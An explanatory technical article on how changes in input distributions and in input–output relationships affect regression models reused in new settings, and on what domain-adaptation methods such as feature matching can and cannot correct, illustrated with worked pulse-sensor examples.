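# Marginal and conditional distribution shift in regression: what transfer-learning methods correct and what they leave uncorrected

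## What can change when a regression model is reused

Regression means predicting a number, such as a house's price from its floor area or a person's exertion from a pulse sensor reading. An analyst collects examples that contain both the inputs, X, and the output, Y, and fits a model, a rule that predicts Y from X, to those examples. The true output of an example is its label. To judge the model, the analyst averages the squared differences between prediction and label over examples not used for fitting. This average is the mean squared error.

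A low error on such examples is good evidence that the model will predict well on further examples from the same population. But people fit models in one setting and use them in another. A hospital buys a model fitted to another hospital's patients, or a company fits a model to data from two hundred volunteers and ships it to everyone who buys its watch. The setting that supplied the training examples is called the source, and the setting where the model is used is called the target. Methods for adapting a model from source to target are known as transfer learning or domain adaptation. Each method assumes something about what has changed between the two settings and what has stayed the same.

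### The parts of a distribution

The joint distribution P(X,Y) records how often each combination of input and output occurs. It splits into two factors in two ways, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out in one line:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

An example can be generated by drawing an input from P(X) and then an output from P(Y|X), the distribution of outputs for that input. Drawing an output from P(Y) first and then an input from P(X|Y) gives the same distribution of examples. A regression model estimates P(Y|X), or at least its mean.

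A marginal shift is a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, and a conditional shift is a change in P(Y|X), the distribution of outputs for a given input. The two can occur separately or together. Sousa, Alexandre and colleagues (2017) tabulate the combinations for classifiers, which predict a category rather than a number, in *Distribution-Based Categorization of Classifier Transfer Learning*. The same combinations exist for regression.

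If the source and target can differ in any way, source data alone cannot determine what to predict in the target. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) makes this point, then adopts the most common solution, which is to assume that one factor of the joint distribution stays the same. Under the covariate shift assumption, P(Y|X) stays fixed while P(X), the distribution of the inputs (or covariates), may change. Label shift, often called target shift when outputs are continuous, instead holds P(X|Y) fixed and lets P(Y) change.

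*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* describes a change in P(Y|X) as perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is what a supervised model is trained to estimate.

### The error formula

Let m_S(x) be the average output at input x in the source, and m_T(x) the average output at the same input in the target. (*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) works with the same pair of functions under the letter μ.) Suppose the source data were so plentiful, and the model so flexible, that the model equals m_S exactly. Its error on a target example then splits in two:

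Y − m_S(X) = [Y − m_T(X)] + [m_T(X) − m_S(X)]

Square both sides and average over the target. The product of the two brackets drops out, because at any given input the deviations of Y from its own average m_T cancel. That leaves

target mean squared error = average of (Y − m_T(X))² + average of (m_S(X) − m_T(X))²

where both averages run over target examples. The average of (Y − m_T(X))² is the target noise, the scatter of the outputs around their own mean. No model that has only X to go on can get below it. The average of (m_S(X) − m_T(X))² is the price of using the source's relationship in the target, and "the gap" will do as a name for it.

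P(X) enters the gap only as a set of weights. If the conditional means m_S and m_T agree at every input, the gap is zero whatever the distribution of inputs, so marginal shift alone adds nothing to it. Marginal shift can raise or lower the noise if outputs are more scattered at some inputs than at others, but no correction to the model would help with that. Conditional shift contributes directly to the gap unless P(Y|X) changes in spread but keeps the same mean. In that case the predictions remain the best available, and only statements about their accuracy become wrong.

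### Four users

In a hypothetical example, a model predicts a wearer's exertion y from a pulse sensor's reading x, both on convenient scales. Among the source users, x follows a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 1, written N(5,1), and y = 2x + 1 plus noise of variance 1. The model has learned this line perfectly, so m_S(x) = 2x + 1 and its error in the source is 1. Four new users then wear the sensor, and the model is not corrected for any of them. The noise variance remains 1 for all users.

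| User | Inputs | True line m_T(x) | m_S(x) − m_T(x) | Gap | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | N(8,1) | 2x + 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B | N(5,1) | 2x + 4 | −3 | 9 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| C | N(5,1) | 3x − 4 | 5 − x | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| D | N(8,1) | 2x − 5 | 6 | 36 | 36 + 1 = 37 |

User A has a faster pulse than the source users but the same relationship between pulse and exertion. This is a pure marginal shift, and the model works as well for User A as it did for the source users.

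User B's readings have the same distribution as the source's, but B's exertion averages 3 higher at every reading. The model's predictions are therefore 3 too low on average, which adds 3² = 9 to the mean squared error.

User C has the same input distribution as the source, but a steeper line. The two lines cross at x = 5, the mean of C's readings, so the model predicts too much below 5 and too little above it. The prediction minus the true value is 5 − x, which has mean zero and a mean square of 1, the variance of x. C's average exertion and the average prediction are both 11, the same as the source's average, so comparing averages alone would not reveal these errors.

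User D's sensor reads 3 too high. D's true pulse z follows N(5,1) and D's exertion is 2z + 1, so D differs from source users only in the sensor. The model receives x = z + 3. As a function of x, D's exertion is 2(x − 3) + 1 = 2x − 5, so the model's prediction of 2x + 1 is always 6 too high.

A and D have exactly the same inputs, so examining the readings can't distinguish them, even though the error is 1 for one and 37 for the other.

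Marginal shift also matters once the relationship has changed, because it changes the inputs at which the model uses the wrong line. If someone has the same line as user C but readings from N(8,1), the difference 5 − x has mean −3 and variance 1. The gap is then 9 + 1 = 10 and the error is 11, compared with 2 for user C.

### When a change in inputs does cost something

The shift did not harm User A's predictions because the model was exactly m_S. Real models only approximate the regression function, with accuracy that varies across inputs.

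Suppose the true relationship is y = x² plus noise of variance 1 in both source and target, and an analyst fits a straight line. For source inputs from N(5,1), the best line is 10x − 24. Its mean squared error is 3, of which 1 comes from the noise and 2 from the curvature that a line cannot fit. If the target inputs come from N(8,1), the same line has an error of 120, although the relationship is unchanged. The best line for the target inputs is 16x − 63, which has an error of 3.

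A regression model is misspecified when no setting of its coefficients reproduces the true mean function. Assuming covariate shift, Zhang and colleagues write the target error as the noise plus the mean squared difference between the true and fitted functions over target inputs. A correctly specified model has one set of coefficients that makes this difference zero for any inputs, but the best coefficients for a misspecified model depend on which inputs occur. In *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) likewise explain that covariate shift can spoil ordinary training when the model is not expressive enough, because fitting the source is then not the same as fitting the target.

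Extrapolation is a separate problem that a flexible model does not solve. Only about one in 740 source readings is above 8, compared with half of user A's, so the source data contain almost no evidence about exertion at those readings. The straight-line model does well there because the analyst's assumption of linearity happened to be true.

In the extreme case, some target inputs never occur in the source. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the size of a conditional shift then has no definite value. The source distribution determines P(Y|X) only where source inputs occur, so its values elsewhere can be chosen arbitrarily, and the average difference over target inputs depends on that choice. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing P(Y|X) in the source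 and target only over inputs that are common in both.

Chen and Xia prefer a new definition. They pair source inputs with nearby target inputs, using the optimal plan for moving one distribution onto the other (with a penalty term that makes the plan unique), and compare the output distributions across each pair. This always gives a number, but the number doesn't show whether the line has changed. Without the penalty, one optimal plan here pairs every source reading with the target reading 3 higher. The output distributions then differ by 6 for user A, whose line never changed, and by 0 for user D, whose line did. This does no harm in Chen and Xia's intended use, a bound on the error that also counts the distance between the inputs. But to decide whether the source's line still holds at a given reading, we have to compare the output distributions at the same x.

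### A warning about names

"Conditional shift" has two meanings in the literature. Here it always means a change in P(Y|X), as it does in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (2026). *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) used it for a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) fixed, and many later papers have followed that usage. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, use it for any change in P(X|Y) and call a change in P(Y|X) "concept shift". *HADUA* (2026), a method for recognising emotions in people who were not in the training data, is meant to align conditional distributions as well as marginal ones, but its conditional distributions are those of the inputs within each emotion category, P(X|Y).

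Among source users with an exertion of 11, the average reading is 5. Among people like user A with an exertion of 11, it is 5.6, because A's readings tend to be high and an exertion of 11 more often comes from a high reading with negative noise. P(X|Y) has therefore changed for user A, which is a conditional shift by Abdelsamea and colleagues' definition, even though the model's predictions for A are as good as they could be. Sousa and colleagues note that for classifiers, too, P(X|Y) changes if P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not.

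A label shift normally also causes a conditional shift. If the average exertion rises from 11 to 17 while P(X|Y) stays the same as in the source, as the label shift assumption requires, the line that predicts exertion from the reading moves from 2x + 1 to 2x + 2.2. The source model's error then rises from 1 to 2.44.

A change in P(Y|X) has many other names. Lin and Reimherr (2025), in *Fixed-Gaussian Spectral Algorithms*, list concept shift, model shift and posterior drift as equivalents, and Sousa and colleagues call it response shift. Several of these writers add the condition that P(X) stays the same, which would exclude user D. Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, complain that the field has no accepted terminology, and *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) reports that new terms have kept appearing since an attempt at standardisation in 2012. The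 only safe way to tell which change an unfamiliar paper means is to find the formula and check whether it conditions on X or on Y.

### Where conditional shift comes from

An unrecorded variable can change P(Y|X) even if the underlying law is the same for everyone. Suppose exertion is always 2x + 1 + 3u plus noise, where u is 1 for people who take a drug that slows the heart and 0 for the rest, and the data do not include u. If no source user takes the drug, the source line is 2x + 1. User B takes it, so B's line is 2x + 4. More generally, the average exertion at a reading x is 2x + 1 plus three times the share of drug-takers among people with that reading, so it changes whenever that share changes.

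*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the unrecorded variable influences both the inputs and the output. When that variable's distribution changes, P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change at once, and then neither the covariate shift assumption nor the label shift assumption holds. The paper also shows that the source model may have been misleading from the start. In its simulation, the output rises with the input within every environment, but the average of the unrecorded variable differs between environments. A linear regression on the pooled data therefore has a negative slope, which describes the pooled data accurately but is wrong for every environment.

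Instruments are another cause. User D's sensor could be miscalibrated, or D could wear it in a different spot. Lemberger and Panico treat this as a separate category, "subspace mapping", in which the objects are the same but an unknown distortion affects the features that describe them. The instrument that measures the output can also drift. *Adaptive Defective Area Identification in Material Surface* (2023) deals with measurements whose location and scale fluctuate when the experimenter controls conditions poorly, and models the change as multiplying by one constant and adding another. Adding 3 to every measured output produces user B's case. Multiplying by 1.5 and subtracting 5.5 turns the source line into user C's, but it would also increase the noise, which is unchanged in C's case.

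People's bodies also differ. Two people with the same pulse may be working at different rates because one is fitter or has a larger heart, and user C could be such a person. Similarly, in medical imaging, Abdelsamea and colleagues mention that the shape and radiological appearance of a tumour may differ between demographic groups. They classify this as a change in P(X|Y), but a change in how a disease looks will usually also change what can be inferred about the disease from a given image.

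Sometimes the meaning of the output changes. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) gives the example of a prognosis model for flu patients, trained on labels that distinguish remission from complications. By the time the model is in use, doctors count more things as complications. Abdelsamea and colleagues list diagnostic criteria, clinical guidelines and outcome definitions among the causes of such changes. In regression, the plainest case is a human rating. If y is the wearer's own rating of exertion, and one wearer gives 3 points more than the source users would for the same effort, the error is 10, as it was for user B, but neither the body nor the sensor is the cause.

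How common each kind of shift is depends on the data. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, argue that shifts in computer vision are mainly marginal, because people label images consistently across datasets, while shifts in tabular data are mainly changes in P(Y|X), because important variables are often missing. Many regression problems in medicine and the social sciences use tabular data.

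## Why most transfer methods correct only the inputs

Unsupervised domain adaptation adapts a model using labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Most methods for it, including most of those designed for regression, align only the marginal distribution, according to Yang, Ren and Luo (2024) in *COD*. Ghosh, Chugh and colleagues (2024), who recognise people's movements from wearable sensors, also say this of most methods in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Action Recognition via Self-Ensembling and Conditional Embedding Alignment*, and add that the few methods that address conditional distributions often need labelled target data. In *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) use a common definition that limits "domain adaptation" to cases where the distribution of the inputs differs and the task, which for them includes P(Y|X), stays the same.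 They think that most situations that call for transfer learning are of this kind.

Most transfer methods correct only the inputs, even though a marginal shift alone does not change the relationship between inputs and output from source to target. This is partly because of the field's history, but mainly because unlabelled data contain no information about a change in that relationship.

### What unlabelled data leave open

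An analyst with labelled source data and unlabelled target data can estimate P(X) and P(Y|X) for the source, but only P(X) for the target. Any P(Y|X) is compatible with a given P(X), so the target inputs cannot rule out any relationship between X and Y.

Users A and D both have readings from N(8,1), while the source readings come from N(5,1). An obvious correction is to subtract 3 from the new readings so that they match the source distribution. For user D, this undoes the sensor's fault and reduces the error from 37 to 1. User A's sensor was accurate, so the same correction makes A's predictions 6 too low and raises the error from 1 to 37. Adaptation that increases the target error is called negative transfer.

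Any method, however sophisticated, that uses only the source data and the unlabelled readings must give A and D the same prediction at a given reading x, because those data are the same for both users. The true averages at x are 2x + 1 and 2x − 5, which are 6 apart, so the squared distances from any single prediction to them sum to at least 18. With the noise included, the two users' expected squared errors must sum to at least 20. Predicting the midpoint, 2x − 2, gives each user an error of 10.

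For users B and C, whose readings already match the source's, a method that compares inputs finds nothing to correct.

Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that some pairs of tasks have indistinguishable training data even though reweighting the source examples greatly improves learning in one task and badly harms it in the other. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models*, where they factorise the joint distribution as P(Y)P(X|Y). If P(X|Y) can change freely, the source data and the target inputs do not determine P(X|Y) in the target. They determine it only if the analyst restricts the possible changes, for instance to shifting and rescaling the inputs.

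Anyone without target labels has to bring in an assumption from outside the data. The simplest is that P(Y|X), the relationship between inputs and output, has not changed, which leaves only the inputs to correct. However, Zhang, Gong and colleagues report that P(Y|X) usually does change between domains.

### The bound behind many of the methods

Theory pushed in the same direction. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) ask when a classifier with a low source error will also have a low target error. They treat problems with two classes and measure error as the share of wrong answers. Write e_S(h) and e_T(h) for the source and target errors of a model h, chosen from some fixed class of models. Apart from a term for the limited size of the samples, their bound is

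e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½ d + λ

Here d is a divergence between the two input distributions. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and d is twice the largest difference between these fractions for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, e_S(h*) + e_T(h*), that a single model h* in the class can achieve.

The bound follows from adding three inequalities. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target inputs on which h and h* disagree. This share exceeds the corresponding source share by at most ½ d, by the definition of d. In the source, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most a share e_S(h) + e_S(h*) of inputs.

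Source labels are enough to measure the source error, and unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the divergence, but measuring λ requires target labels. A simpler bound in the same paper replaces λ with the average difference between the source and target labelling functions, which Ben-David and colleagues "expect to be small". They then focus on the divergence. Their expectation is reasonable in one of their examples, where a spam filter moves from one group of users to a new user who receives different email but mostly agrees with the others about what counts as spam.

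Requiring a small λ is weaker than assuming covariate shift, because P(Y|X) may change as long as some model in the class still does well in both settings. Ben-David and colleagues say that if no such model exists, minimising the source error cannot be expected to produce a good target classifier.

The approach also works for regression. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, replaced the divergence with a "discrepancy distance" suited to any loss function, and *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) has a version for squared error, in which the last term is called adaptability. Still, most of the attention has gone to classification. Redko and colleagues' table of bounds has 24 entries, 16 of which leave out regression. The table also marks 16 entries as containing a term that the analyst cannot estimate.

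### How feature matching works

Since the source error and the divergence are the terms we can measure, a natural approach is to train a model to make both small. Feature alignment does this with a neural network in two parts. The lower part, g, turns an input x into features z, and the upper part, h, turns the features into a prediction. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the source error, and also adjusts g to make the distributions of source and target features similar.

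Maximum mean discrepancy compares pairs of examples using a measure of similarity between their feature values, usually exp(−γ(z − z′)²), which is 1 for identical values and approaches 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity between two source examples, plus the average similarity between two target examples, minus twice the average similarity between a source example and a target example. With the raw readings as features and γ = ½, the three averages for the source and user A (or D) are 0.58, 0.58 and 0.13, so the squared discrepancy is 0.90. Once we subtract 3 from the target readings, all three averages are 0.58 and the discrepancy is zero. Training adds the discrepancy, multiplied by some weight, to the source error and adjusts the network's parameters to lower the total.

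Domain-adversarial training, described in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), uses a second network, called a discriminator, instead of a formula. The discriminator receives an example's features and predicts whether the example came from the source or the target. Training improves the discriminator, while adjusting g to make the discriminator's predictions worse and the source predictions better. If the discriminator ends up no better than guessing, the features contain nothing it can use to tell source from target.

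Ben-David and colleagues show that the divergence in the bound can be estimated from the error rate of the best classifier at telling source from target. If source readings come from N(5,1) and target readings from N(8,1), the best cut-off is 6.5. About 93.3% of target readings lie above it, compared with 6.7% of source readings. The divergence is twice the difference between these shares, or 1.73 out of a maximum of 2. It would be zero if the same share of source and target readings lay above every possible cut-off.

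Neither procedure uses any quantity that depends on target labels. Both need λ to be small and to stay small as the features change.

### Matching can ruin the best joint model

The best joint model depends on the features, so changing the features can make it better or worse. The table gives the lowest sum of source and target mean squared error that a single straight line can achieve, first with the raw readings and then after subtracting 3 from the target user's readings.

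| User | Raw readings | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 |
| D | 7.5 | 2 |

With the raw readings, the line 2x + 1 is correct for both the source and user A, so the only error is noise. After matching, A's exertion at a matched reading z is 2z + 7, and the source's is 2z + 1. The best single line is then 2z + 4, which is wrong by 3 for both. Matching helps with user D, however. No line fits both the source and D well with the raw readings (the best one has an error of about 3.8 in each), but after matching, the two relationships are the same.

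The original model's source error is 1 throughout, and matching reduces the divergence to zero for both users. Everything the analyst can measure is the same for A and D, both before and after the correction.

A more flexible model could fit both the source and D fairly well without any matching, by following 2x + 1 at low readings and 2x − 5 at high ones, which would lower λ. But a more flexible class also contains more pairs of models that might disagree, so its divergence tends to be larger.

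In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed a classification problem that can be solved perfectly until the source and target inputs are matched. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 belong to class 1. The rule "class 1 between −½ and 3/2" is always right in both settings. Adding 1 to the source inputs and subtracting 1 from the target inputs spreads both evenly between 0 and 1, so they match exactly, but class 1 is now the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. At every point, any rule is then wrong in exactly one of the two settings, so its two error rates sum to 1 and lowering the source error raises the target error.

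The same labelling rule applied in both settings before the matching, so the matching itself created the conditional shift in the features. The same is true in User A's case. Stability of P(Y|X) for the original inputs therefore does not guarantee stability for learned features. Abdelsamea and colleagues raise a practical version of this problem in medical imaging, where enforcing invariance too strongly may suppress differences between demographic groups or imaging protocols that matter for diagnosis.

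### The least damage that matching can do

When the outputs have different distributions in source and target, perfectly matching the feature distributions forces a minimum combined error across the two settings. In classification, if the features have the same distribution in both, so do the predictions, because the same h produces them. Suppose that class 1 makes up half of the source examples and 90% of the target examples, and that the model assigns a share p of the examples in each setting to class 1. Its error is at least |p − 0.5| in the source and at least |p − 0.9| in the target, so the two errors sum to at least 0.4 for any p.

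Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound, which also covers features that match only partly:

e_S + e_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y is the distance between the source and target label distributions, and d_Z is the distance between their feature distributions. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The theorem assumes that there are two classes, that the input fully determines the label, and that d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. Tachet des Combes and colleagues later extended it to any number of classes and to noisy labels. The theorem still holds when the source and target use different transformations.

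Because the bound is so general, it can be very loose, so a low value is not evidence that matching is safe. In the example with 50% and 90%, it guarantees only that the total error is at least 0.07, while counting gives 0.4. For the problem with inputs between −1 and 2, the bound is zero because half the examples belong to class 1 in both settings, but the actual total is 1. Zhao and colleagues point out this limitation.

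They also tested for the effect by applying domain-adversarial training to three collections of digit images with somewhat different label distributions. In all four transfers that they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The decline could have other causes, but an experiment by Tachet des Combes and colleagues supports the explanation. In 100 transfer tasks, they reweighted the source classes towards their estimated shares in the target before matching. This improved on ordinary domain-adversarial training by 6.55% on average, with especially large gains when the label distributions differed a lot.

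The regression counterpart comes from research on fairness. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) considers two demographic groups and requires the predictions to have the same distribution in both. The root mean squared errors of the two groups must then sum to at least the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of their true outputs. This distance is the root mean squared difference between the two groups' outputs when they are paired to make that difference as small as possible. Perfectly matched features would also give the predictions the same distribution in source and target, so the same bound would apply.

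The reasoning resembles the counting argument. Pairing each output with its own prediction is one way of pairing the two distributions, so the root mean squared error in a group is at least the distance between the distribution of its outputs and that of its predictions. Both groups have the same distribution of predictions, so if their output distributions are far apart, the predictions must be far from at least one of them. It follows that the two groups' mean squared errors must sum to at least half the squared difference between their average outputs, which is an easier bound to use.

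User A's exertion averages 17 and the source's averages 11, so after perfect matching the errors on the source and on A must sum to at least 18. Noise raises the actual minimum to the 20 in the table. If we keep the model that is best for the source, the error is 1 on the source and 37 on A. User D's exertion has the same distribution as the source's, so the bound is zero, and matching is the right correction for D.

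Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, express the error that invariance causes as an average over the pooled data. If the features give no information about which setting an example came from, the mean squared error is at least the part of the output's variance that the setting alone explains. This part equals the variance times the squared correlation between the output and the setting. With equally many examples from the source and user A, the output has a variance of 14, of which 9 comes from the difference between the two averages. The bound is then 9 per example, which agrees with a sum of 18 over the two settings. With one target example in ten, the bound drops to 3.2, but the pooled average can then look acceptable even when the few target examples have very large errors. They also work out the trade-off for partial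 matching, where giving up some invariance allows a lower error.

Computing any of these bounds requires some knowledge of the target's outputs, which people sometimes have. For example, if the new users are athletes, they surely exert themselves more on average than the source users did, which is a good reason not to force the two groups' features to match.

### Habits from image classification

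Much of the work on feature matching developed around image classification, where its assumptions are easier to defend. The label of a photograph usually comes from a person looking at the same photograph that the model receives. The digit seven has the same label on an envelope as on the front of a house, and two annotators will rarely disagree about it. Zeng and colleagues make this point about computer vision. Exertion, by contrast, isn't visible in a pulse reading, so its label has to come from another instrument or from the wearer.

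Classes also tend to form clusters, which makes it possible to correct some changes that would be ambiguous in regression. Suppose that the readings of two equally common classes follow N(0,1) and N(10,1) in the source, so that the best cut-off is 5. In the target all readings are 3 higher, so the clusters lie around 3 and 13. The old cut-off still sorts about 99% of the target examples correctly. An analyst can use its predictions as pseudo-labels, in place of the true labels, and compare each target cluster with the source cluster of the same class. Both have moved by 3. The analyst doesn't need to know whether the sensor reads too high or the underlying values really are higher, because the class is the same in either case.

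Ghosh and colleagues turn this idea into a training procedure. They train a network on labelled source data and use it to give pseudo-labels to the target examples. For each activity, they compute the maximum mean discrepancy between the source examples of that activity and the target examples with that pseudo-label. They then train the network to reduce the sum of these discrepancies together with the source error, updating the pseudo-labels as the network changes. Wrong pseudo-labels pull examples towards the wrong class, and further training can reinforce the mistake, so they average predictions over past rounds to make the pseudo-labels more stable. On four datasets, the full method improved the average macro-F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts every activity equally, by about 4 to 12% over six earlier methods.

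This procedure aligns the distribution of learned features within each class, P(X|Y). Tachet des Combes and colleagues give a condition under which matching only the overall feature distributions, after adjusting for class proportions, also aligns every class. The feature space must divide into separate regions, one for each class, and each class must stay in its own region in both source and target. If the clusters in the example had moved by 7, the lower one would have crossed the cut-off, nearly all of its pseudo-labels would have been wrong, and the condition would have failed.

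A continuous output has no such regions. Yang and colleagues note that matching P(X|Y = y) separately for every value y would mean solving infinitely many matching problems. They instead propose a single measure that covers all values of y at once, one of several alignment methods designed for regression. Pseudo-labels also stop being useful. The source model gives every reading x from user D the pseudo-label 2x + 1, which is 6 too high. These pseudo-labels lie exactly on the source line, so refitting a model to them would give the same line. Because there are no gaps between clusters, even a small displacement of the readings makes every pseudo-label wrong, and the error grows with the displacement.

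Research on wearable sensors also makes this assumption, sometimes explicitly. *Incremental Real-Time Personalization in Human Activity Recognition Using Domain Adaptive Batch Normalization* (Mazankiewicz, Böhm and Bergés, 2020) treats each smartphone user as a separate domain and assumes that P(Y|X) is the same for all source users and the target user, so differences in how people move count as covariate shift. The method standardises the values inside the network with each user's own mean and variance, which it updates as new measurements arrive. In an experiment with 44 people and five activities, accuracy rose by a median of 4% and by up to 14% for some individuals.

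These gains are in tension with the assumption that P(Y|X) is equal across users. If it were, the best prediction for a given measurement would be the same for everyone, but after standardisation two users with the same measurement can receive different predictions because their averages differ. The gains suggest that some users differed from the others in the way that user D does, although standardisation could also help a network that predicts poorly on unfamiliar inputs. In the pulse example, standardising each user's readings has the same effect as subtracting 3 from A's and D's, which would make D's predictions exactly right and A's 6 too low.

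### What a changed relationship costs a classifier

Changes in P(Y|X) also matter less in classification than in regression, at least when the measure is error rate. Suppose that 90% of source examples with a certain input belong to class 1, but only 70% of target examples with that input do. Class 1 is still the best prediction. Its error rate rises from 10% to 30%, but no other prediction would do better, so the increase counts as noise and the gap is zero.

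A gap appears only when the probability crosses one half. If it falls to 40%, the old answer is wrong 60% of the time and the best answer 40% of the time, so the gap is 0.2. Even a complete reversal, from certainty of one class to certainty of the other, produces a gap of no more than 1.

With squared error, a change in the conditional mean increases the error by the square of the change. User B's offset of 3 added 9 to the error, and an offset of 60 would add 3,600. Any change adds some error, and there is no limit to how much a large one can add. An offset of 0.1 adds only 0.01, however, so very small changes do little harm.

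How much an uncorrected change in P(Y|X) matters depends on how people use and score the output. A doctor who reads a classifier's output as a 90% probability of disease is misled if the true figure has become 70%. A regression model used only to trigger an alarm above some threshold can tolerate errors that leave its predictions on the same side of that threshold. But the experiments on digits and activities measure accuracy or a similar score, so a method can do well on them while leaving changes in P(Y|X) that would cause large errors in regression.

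### Where correcting the inputs is right

The covariate shift assumption is sometimes justified as well as convenient. Zhang, Gong and colleagues imagine patients who go to different clinics according to the severity of their symptoms. The distribution of symptoms, X, then differs between clinics. But among patients with the same symptoms, the choice of clinic gives no further information about the disease, Y, so P(Y|X) is the same in every clinic. The same holds whenever the selection of examples depends only on the recorded inputs, as when a company samples volunteers by age and the model includes age. The assumption fails if selection also depends on something unrecorded that affects the output, as when a doctor refers patients based on an impression that nobody wrote down.

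Theoretical results also support correcting the inputs in such cases. Besides the lower bound, Zhao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the target error with three terms: the source error, a divergence between the input distributions, and the average difference between the labelling functions. Under the covariate shift assumption, the third term is zero because the labelling functions are the same, so a low source error and similar input distributions are enough to ensure a low target error. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, also describe settings in which unlabelled target data provably help and most of the examples needed can be unlabelled. However, they show that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

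Reweighting and matching rely on different assumptions about P(Y|X). Reweighting keeps each source input paired with its own output and changes only how much each example counts, so it relies on P(Y|X) being stable for the original inputs. Matching changes the inputs themselves, so P(Y|X) must be stable after the change. In the earlier example, a straight line is fitted to y = x², which holds in both source and target. Reweighting moves this line towards the best one for the target inputs, if there are enough source examples at those inputs. Subtracting 3 from the target inputs and keeping the source line would match the inputs just as well, but would raise the error from 120 to 1,560.

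## Finding out which kind of shift has occurred

Unlabelled data cannot show whether P(Y|X) has changed, so an analyst has to label some target examples to find out. Comparing the source and target inputs first is still worthwhile, because it takes very little effort and the result is used again in a later step. After that, it makes sense to label a small random sample of target examples, examine the model's errors on them, and then estimate how much of the rise in error comes from the change in inputs and how much from any change in P(Y|X).

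### Comparing the inputs

The analyst pools source and target inputs, marks each with its origin, and trains a classifier to predict the origin from the input. The classifier's accuracy on held-out examples measures how much the inputs differ. With equal numbers from each setting, an accuracy of 50% means the classifier found no difference. The best possible classifier is right 93.3% of the time for users A and D, and 50% for B and C.

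When there are many inputs, the analyst can also check which inputs the classifier relies on. Cai and colleagues did this for a model trained only on people aged 25 or under and then applied to everyone. The classifier relied most on age, as it should have.

Monitoring a model's predictions as well as its inputs adds no information about the relationship between inputs and outcomes. The model computes its predictions from the inputs alone, so if the distribution of inputs stays the same, the distribution of predictions does too. The predictions have mean 11 and variance 4 for the source users and for B and C, even though the model's errors are larger for B and C. For A and D, the mean is 17. An alarm based on inputs or predictions would therefore go off for A, whose predictions need no correction, but not for B or C.

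### What a few labels show

The labelled examples should be a random sample of the target population. If the labels come only from people who volunteered or complained, that selection introduces another shift.

A residual is the label minus the prediction. Three properties of the residuals are worth checking: their mean, their slope when plotted against the prediction, and their variance around that sloping line. With unlimited labels, the four users would give these values:

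| User | Mean residual | Slope against prediction | Variance around the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source users | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | −6 | 0 | 1 |

Twenty labels per user are enough to detect the changes in B, C and D, because the standard error is about 0.22 for the mean and 0.11 for the slope. The analyst needs more labels to detect smaller changes, such as about 90 per user for an 80% chance of detecting an offset of 0.3 at the 5% significance level.

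These checks describe the change without identifying its cause. B's drug and D's faulty sensor both produce a constant offset. If only the variance increases, the outputs may have become noisier, or the target may contain groups whose errors cancel. For example, if the residuals average 3 for half the users and −3 for the other half, their overall mean and slope are zero and their variance is 10.

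A misspecified model can produce residuals that suggest the relationship has changed when it has not. For example, the straight line 10x − 24, fitted to y = x² on inputs from N(5,1), has residuals with a mean of 9 and a slope of 0.6 against its predictions when used on inputs from N(8,1). These residuals look like the result of an offset and a steeper line, but the line makes the same errors in the source at the same inputs. At x = 7, it is 3 too low on average in both settings. The analyst therefore has to compare target residuals with source residuals at similar inputs.

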